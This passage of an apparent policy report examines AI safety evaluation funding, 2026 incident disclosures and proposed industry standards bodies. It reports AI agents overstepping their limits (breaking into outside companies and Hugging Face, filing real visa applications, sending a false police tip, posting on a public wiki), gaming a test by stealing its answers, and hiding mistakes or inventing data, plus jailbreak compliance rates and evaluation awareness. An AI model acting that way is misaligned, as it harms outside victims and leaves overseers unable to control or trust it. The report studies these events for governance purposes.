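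The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agreed that pooled or government money would be better and said it was paying directly because neither was available. Any large developer could help start such a pool, but it would then have to persuade its rivals to join.

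| Supplier of tests | Main source of money | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Early access to models |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | Early access to models |
| METR | Donors | Early or inside access; developers have also given it computing credits |
| Accenture's evaluators | Anthropic and Accenture | Inside access and money |
| AI Safety Fund projects | Four developers and philanthropists | Money |
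| MLCommons | Member organisations, including developers | Membership fees |
| University researchers | Mostly public and charitable grants | Usually only public access to models |

Even evaluators that take no fees from developers may not be fully independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Investors in AI companies fund some of the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement in the oil industry.

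These links could bias a result in either direction. The charities worry a great deal about catastrophic risk, so evaluators who depend on them might exaggerate a danger as easily as hide one. The links matter less for a published test, which a sceptic can rerun, than for a report based on evidence that only the evaluator and the company have seen.

### Who runs the tests?

Suppliers of free tools often don't know who uses them, since anyone can download open-source software without reporting back. Companies' own publications are a better guide to who uses them, though they leave out unpublished tests.

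The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI did not. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and may grade harshly, but the pattern fits the prediction that testing would be patchy.

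Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, soon began to publish more. In August 2025, it reported Grok 4's results on WMDP, Cybench and several other tests that outsiders had built. This free riding was useful, since xAI learned something about its model and the tests' suppliers lost nothing. If the tests hadn't existed, xAI might well have published less. However, xAI had released the model to the public about six weeks before it published the results.

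DeepSeek also used other people's tests. It released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025 and published results from six public sets of safety questions in a *Nature* paper that September. One set came from earlier work by Anthropic. The questions mostly cover everyday harms such as bias and dangerous advice, and they are a much weaker test of whether a model could help with a major attack.

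Outsiders can fill some of this gap, because anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, so its choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny, but other researchers can test the same weights. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own assessment of Chinese and American models in July 2025, including their risks in hacking, biology and deception.

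None of this testing fully replaces testing by the developer. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could examine an open-weight model only after its release. They also couldn't see how it had behaved during training or inside the company.

Most of these examples date from 2025, and some of the companies may have improved since. The European Union now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, as Felstead notes. That duty applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so it could cover some developers who have ignored the free tests. It does little about models that developers keep for their own use.

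### Tests that flatter the company

A company that publishes its own test results also chooses which ones to publish. If a mediocre model has an even chance of passing each of five independent tests, its developer has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise. If a rival instead picks one test in advance and publishes the result either way, the chance of a pass falls to 50%.

The 2025 cross-test between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that rivals can help with safety testing. Anthropic published results in which OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published some in which Claude did better than its own models. Anthropic also published findings on misuse that were embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that the two had agreed to go easy on each other. But only these two companies took part, both voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide would be less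 likely to volunteer.

Government testing is a weaker check on unreleased models than it looks. An institute that needs a company's permission has some reason not to offend it, and a company that can choose among several evaluators can invite the ones it finds easiest to work with. Publishing every result, or letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator, would reduce this problem. Outside testing is a much stronger check on models already on sale, because universities and foreign governments can test them without the company's approval.

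A test can also unintentionally make a model look better than it is. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Apollo lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. An honest rival or government institute can get the same misleadingly good result as the company.

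## The record of AI developers on incident data

Anyone can run a published test on a model already on sale, but most failures during training and testing leave a record only in the developer's logs. Others find out if the developer tells them, if a victim notices, or if the model leaves traces on the public internet, all of which happened in 2026.

### What the Forum's members tell one another

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information to share. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological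 weapon. Only members receive the information.

Setting up the agreement took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information it covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The exchange also helped the Forum write guidance and build test questions for biology and cybersecurity requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. The Forum's May 2026 brief adds that recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company can use a rival's report to make its model resist an attack, but not to make the model more attractive to customers.

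Outsiders can check very little of this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called the details of how members implement and use the agreement "unclear". The Forum's two later updates describe safety improvements at member firms, but not how many reports members have exchanged or which members sent them. All six companies may be contributing reports, or some may only be reading them.

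A company's own mistakes also don't fit easily into any of the three categories, which mostly cover what attackers do to models and what models can do. One such mistake, a badly configured test environment, was behind several of the summer's breaches. The Forum does seem to want members to share near misses, since it says voluntary channels suit them better than legal reporting does.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, exchanging information about the distillation of their models. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

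The April story about distillation is the clearest example so far of named rivals using the channel, and two explanations fit it equally well. Companies may share most readily when sharing protects their revenue, or when they are not to blame for what they report. A company that reports distillation is the victim of an outsider, while one that reports a breakout by its own model is admitting a failure. The story may also not be typical of how the channel is used, because members would be unwise to publicise an exchange about biological weapons.

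### Who disclosed what in 2026

The breakouts that began to emerge in July were a much better test, because they were embarrassing and potentially useful to every developer. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. They had broken in to steal the answers to a test of hacking ability that they were taking. On the way, they had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI reported the flaw to that company, which gave the software's other users a chance of getting a safer version.

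More details came out in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and that 700 had joined the attack.

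Anthropic moved quickly after OpenAI's announcement. It began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found its three cases by the next day. On 27 July it told its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three victims. It published its account on 30 July. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, a model put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

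The next report came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which disclosed on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access this time, so blocking access would not have been the right fix.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular described the fault as the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

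In early September, four outside researchers revealed that they had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and the researchers had rebuilt its deleted pages from the site's history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, not a security incident.

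On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Models had hidden mistakes, invented data, looked for other people's credentials and put files on public websites without asking. OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. Any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. However, OpenAI decides which category a case falls into, so it has considerable control over its own deadlines.

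Two days later, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had told all the relevant labs in late July, so Google had kept quiet for about seven weeks. According to Willison (2026), Google said it had not disclosed the break-ins because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

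In October, Anthropic reported another set of cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Developer and case | When it began | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
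| OpenAI, Hugging Face | June–July | 16–21 July | Hugging Face reported the attack, then OpenAI identified its own models |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | 30 July | Anthropic published its review |
| Meta, one company | – | 5 August | Meta confirmed it to reporters |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | 4 September | Outside researchers published a report |
| OpenAI, six further cases | October 2025 | 16 September | OpenAI published them |
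| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reported it, then Google confirmed it |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May | 9 October | Anthropic told the government, then published a report |

### Searching is easier to start than disclosing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search and probably led, less directly, to the discoveries at Google and Meta. If so, one company's announcement led to the discovery of breaches at three rivals in about ten days. The warning seems to have spread through Irregular, a supplier that the rivals shared. Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and Irregular told its other customers before the end of the month. The warning may also have spread through the Forum's private channel, but there is no public evidence that it did.

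Anthropic told the public within a week of finding its cases, even though the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Google had the same warning and Anthropic's example, but it didn't tell the public until a newspaper became involved. Three of the seven disclosures in the table began with someone other than the developer.

A company might wait to disclose a case because it expects to lose less by staying silent. Suppose it loses 4, in reputation and legal costs, by disclosing the case itself, and 10 if a newspaper reports it first. Silence then has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Google had a poor chance of keeping its case secret, since its contractor and the three victims all knew. Many near misses inside a laboratory have no victim, so exposure is far less likely and the company has a much stronger incentive to say nothing.

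OpenAI disclosed six cases, though by this reasoning it should have kept most of them to itself. It had just lost credibility over the wiki, so it had more to gain than usual from looking candid. Its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, also told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped to inform future standards and regulations. Regulators are more likely to copy a developer's reporting rules if it publishes them first.

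Anthropic also disclosed some near misses. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Competitors can learn a lot from these disclosures about where to look for their own problems, and no law seems to have required Anthropic to publish them.

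The theory predicted that few developers would regularly publish detailed accounts of near misses without a legal duty or a private reward. Two developers have now done so, at least for a few months and under unusual public scrutiny. OpenAI's record of meeting its deadlines will be more impressive if it continues when breakouts are getting little public attention.

### Laws that missed the main case

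California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a committee hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the attack could fall outside SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Every part of that definition is open to argument, so a company might need a long investigation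 to find out whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to start investigations.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents the same way, so a case that one state's law doesn't cover is probably not covered by the other two. A company that must report an incident has to give little more than the date and a short summary. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, although it also sets up an agency to monitor incidents.

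OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face well, but it probably wouldn't cover the wiki, or a model that hides its mistakes from its developer. OpenAI has a sound commercial reason to want a wider duty, because it has promised to publish such cases anyway and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

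The European Union came closer to covering the case. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face. But these reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, and the rules don't require developers to share the lessons with one another, so other developers may keep making a mistake that regulators already know about.

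Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications spurred the first "action" by the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force said that companies had a national security obligation to disclose incidents and repair any damage. It named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

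The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more careful guidance in mid-October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the guidance's main idea, the "control incident", as an event in which an agent exceeds its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance defines near misses separately and gives companies a way to share both kinds of event with the agencies. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, and find the cause before restarting a system.

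This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, probably the visa applications, and perhaps the wiki. It is a good definition, but the guidance is voluntary, so companies in the United States could ignore it in October 2026. The stern demand also had no stated penalty.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies, victims and government testers. Reporting laws had played no part. It recommends that policymakers:

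1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source;
5. specify what data developers must keep;
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
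7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and ensure that the whole industry gets the lessons.

The events of the summer support most of this list. The second item would cover nearly every case in the table. Better tracing might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. Only the seventh item would turn a report to a regulator into a shared good.

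The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about near misses. It argues that a broad duty to report them would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a duty to tell the government. A narrower law would also save the Forum's members trouble. The first argument is the weaker one, because NASA's experience with aviation reports suggests that a large volume is manageable if there is funding for staff. The second is strong, because a frank exchange among engineers is more useful than a cautious form drafted by lawyers.

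A law could meet both concerns by requiring less of companies when an event is minor. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first, and details after the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies combine minor cases into periodic reports that leave out identifying details. These reports would still show which failures keep recurring, but would give a plaintiff much less evidence.

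### What the public can collect for itself

People outside the companies also keep records of AI incidents. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which is free to read and had indexed more than 1,300 incidents by 2026. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that only a few independent databases existed and that they relied mainly on news and other published reports. They are therefore more likely to include visible harm from products already in use than near misses inside a laboratory.

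Incident reporting works reasonably well when ordinary users are the victims. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that a model wiped files and whole business databases without permission. Users who lose files complain loudly, journalists report it, and the OECD's monitor adds an entry, and none of them need to care much about AI safety in general to do so.

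These records vary in quality, however. The OECD's monitor has two entries that seem to describe Meta's August breach, so a researcher counting entries would count it twice. The entries also conflict on how serious the breach was. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred, but according to OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model altered the other company's internal systems. AI wrote both summaries from news coverage.

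Part of the problem is the lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found none as of July 2025. It used the term for both actual harm and near misses, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois exclude most near misses. Totals from two sources can therefore differ widely even if both are accurate.

The researchers who uncovered the wiki posts found a new case, rebuilt the evidence and pushed a large company into a public admission, which is more ambitious than collecting news stories. They fit the description of intense demanders, although they weren't developers. They could do this only because the agents had written on a public website, and they couldn't have found the message board inside OpenAI's own systems.

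Matias and Zhang argue that reporting rules must also cover many companies outside the frontier. Laws such as New York's apply to models trained with a great deal of money and computing power, but a smaller model can be dangerous if given enough freedom and the right tools. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could run a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The original developer of such a model can't see what it does on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from every company in the supply chain, including those that build agents from a model and those that deploy the agents. They would make reporting cheaper and judge risk by an agent's independence, its tools and where it operates.

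That would bring in thousands of organisations with small stakes, what Olson calls a latent group. Most would gain almost nothing from sending a report, so making reports easy to send may not be enough without some reward or a legal duty. One company that serves many of these organisations could do more than most of them combined, much as Irregular did when it passed a single warning to its customers.

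At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which governments would share information about AI incidents. He argued that nearly everything known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also encounter serious failures and near misses (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what to report, then try exchanging the information securely before considering anything larger.

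A small pilot is a sensible start, because a few keen governments can draft a common form for reporting incidents without waiting for the rest. Filling in the form will be harder, because a government can report what went wrong in its own hospitals and ministries, but can report a failure inside a foreign laboratory only if the developer or the developer's government tells it.

### What holds reports back

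Detection was the first obstacle in most of these cases. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April and went unnoticed until the company looked for it in July. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went out in July, and Anthropic found it only in late September. Before the summer, Anthropic had usually run automated checks on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs it later reviewed involved break-ins at real organisations. A company that checked a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. It would have had to check about 39% to have a 95% chance.

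An alarm is also no use if people misread it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. But detection looks like the easiest problem to fix, since Anthropic found its three cases in two days once it had a reason to look.

Rivalry between AI developers explains little of their record on incident data. OpenAI published enough about the Hugging Face attack for Anthropic to base simulations on it, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. Knowing how a competitor's test environment failed helps a company protect its own, but doesn't help it much in winning customers. Rivalry would matter more if a report revealed how a company trains its models or how capable an unreleased model is.

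Blame and legal risk are more persistent obstacles, and they are hard to distinguish. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, California's attorney general opened an investigation and 15 states demanded that the company preserve evidence. After Meta disclosed its own, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to the company calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asking for federal disclosure rules. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for the delay even though the company had reported the false tip itself. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when.

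Legal protection would help with part of this. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability arising from their reports. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the federal task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. In the earlier calculation, if protection cut the loss from disclosing from 4 to 2, a company would come forward once the chance of exposure passed 20% instead of 40%. But relief from regulators doesn't stop victims from suing, and no statute can protect a company from bad publicity.

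The terms of the outside investigation at OpenAI are the best evidence that blame and legal risk matter more than rivalry. The company let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, study how its models had behaved and publish findings that any competitor could read. But the investigators had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. Mission Local reports that they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

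## The record of AI developers on standards

A common standard could have settled in advance what the investigators at OpenAI were allowed to examine. Developers have signed joint safety promises since 2023, and their record of keeping them is some of the best evidence on whether other companies will adopt rules that a few favour.

### What companies did after they signed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

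Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit only for what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

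A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company that guards its model weights well may prefer not to explain how, and some of the later signers, such as Adobe, weren't building frontier models. The scores are a better measure of openness than of safety. Openness still matters for a shared good, because companies can't learn from precautions that their rivals don't disclose.

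The first seven signers did much better on average than the eight that signed in September. That may be because more concerned companies sign sooner. But the White House chose whom to invite, and it started with the leading developers, which also had the most staff to write safety reports. Meta signed on the same day as Anthropic, though it has sounded much less worried.

The pledge companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and when it would consider a risk intolerable. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The eight that hadn't included IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and China's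 Zhipu AI. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time and said it would finish the framework within three months, but it took six months.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework before the summit. These in effect served as the template, and nine other companies followed once governments asked for frameworks. This fits the prediction that a few concerned developers can write a standard. It is weaker evidence on whether the others will follow a demanding one, because a framework is easy to publish and each company decides how strict to make its own.

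Most of the frameworks weren't strict. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally didn't say in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could have raised its score by about half using practices that already existed. Those practices were public and free to use, but companies lacked a reason to bind themselves to them.

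The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index shows a similar gap. Outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Zhipu AI and Meta, which had signed the Seoul pledge, got a D or D−, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't. So signing seems to have made little difference to companies that weren't already fairly careful. But the index gives credit for practices that the top three pioneered, such as publishing a framework, so part of their lead may come from graders expecting other companies to work the same way.

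Even the top three developers have been accused of breaking their commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. They called this a breach of the Seoul pledge, which named nobody to settle such disputes. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

### A standards body planned by three companies

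In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could settle such arguments in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose benchmarks, update them as AI improved and treat any model that scored above certain levels as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would publish technical details, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research. At first they would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them.

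According to Fortune (2026), the compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal would cover any model that a company wanted to distribute in the United States, and the proposed body would work with government agencies and laboratories on national security. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and told Axios that he hoped to see it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

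OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration and reported that it would have the power to block releases from the day it started operating. By joining the other two, Anthropic accepted a weaker body than it wanted, at least at first.

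For a few weeks the government seemed likely to create the body itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported in late August that progress had stalled.

Every account of why the AI regulator plan stalled relies on unnamed sources, and the accounts differ. 李 relays a report that opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled it. Stan, drawing on the same original story, wrote only that the draft had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The best-documented lobbying took place in a mid-August phone call that President Trump made to Zuckerberg, which The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI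 regulator plan* (2026) describes, citing a White House official. By that account, Zuckerberg raised objections but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan. He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's preference for light regulation.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, preferred a rival plan for a voluntary industry body like the one that gives films their age ratings, and complained that the FINRA model would leave AI models "lined up in a queue". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the choice by September was between two kinds of self-regulation. A separate order on AI oversight had failed in May. Semafor reported, again from unnamed sources, that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and that OpenAI had supported the order.

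If these reports are right, Wilson's theory explains only part of what happened. He expected the few companies that would bear the cost of a rule to fight it, but here large developers were on both sides. The opponents had the easier task, since the administration already disliked regulation and they only had to keep it from acting. Nvidia had its own reason to object, because it sells chips to most of these companies and would lose sales if new rules slowed them down.

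According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three began talking before Amodei's September essay called for companies to coordinate. OpenAI gave the first on-the-record confirmation on 15 September, when it said it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the three didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, and cited the airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal).

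Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most of what is known about it comes from this report's unnamed sources. As 李 relays them, the Authority would have four tasks:

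- support testing by outsiders before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

This is a good list of tasks. The third would have helped with the dispute over Gemini, and the second might have replaced the deadlines that OpenAI had to set for itself after the wiki episode. Other developers could use the results of all four, provided the Authority published them.

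By September, the working group had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, but hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. It was still debating whether the Authority should run tests itself. The reports don't explain how the Authority would enforce its rules. Unlike a broker that leaves FINRA, a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models unless a government barred it or large customers refused to buy.

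Membership was also unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations wasn't expected to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though later rounds could include them if their models became capable enough. Seven weeks earlier, Meta had confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. An authority limited to the three developers with the best grades could improve the rules considerably but have little effect on the companies that need them most.

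By early December 2026, the three companies did not appear to have launched the Authority. They still had time to meet their target, but it looked very unlikely that a working body with federal backing would exist before the end of the year, as Hassabis had originally hoped.

### Six signatures at the White House

Five days after the report on the Authority, a larger group signed something else. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

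1. monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of the company's board oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

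The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays two news reports, both based on unnamed sources, that Zuckerberg thought of the accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang helped gather support. If so, the two men who had reportedly helped to stall a regulator then organised the voluntary alternative. They may have wanted to prevent stronger rules, or they may have accepted after a summer of breaches that the industry had to act. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that "the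 whole industry could come to".

The September text had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named its auditor. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

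### Why two Forum members didn't sign

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, and it isn't clear why. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch where the others agreed to it.

Microsoft and Amazon may have stayed out of the accord because they disliked a particular clause, or because their lawyers needed more time to read a draft that had been circulating for only a few days. They are unlikely to object to voluntary safety promises in general, since both signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge, and Nadella had praised Hassabis's more demanding proposal. They could have thought that membership of the Forum was enough, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are also members, and all four signed. The accord was not limited to companies known mainly for their AI models either, since Nvidia, which earns most of its money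 from chips, signed it.

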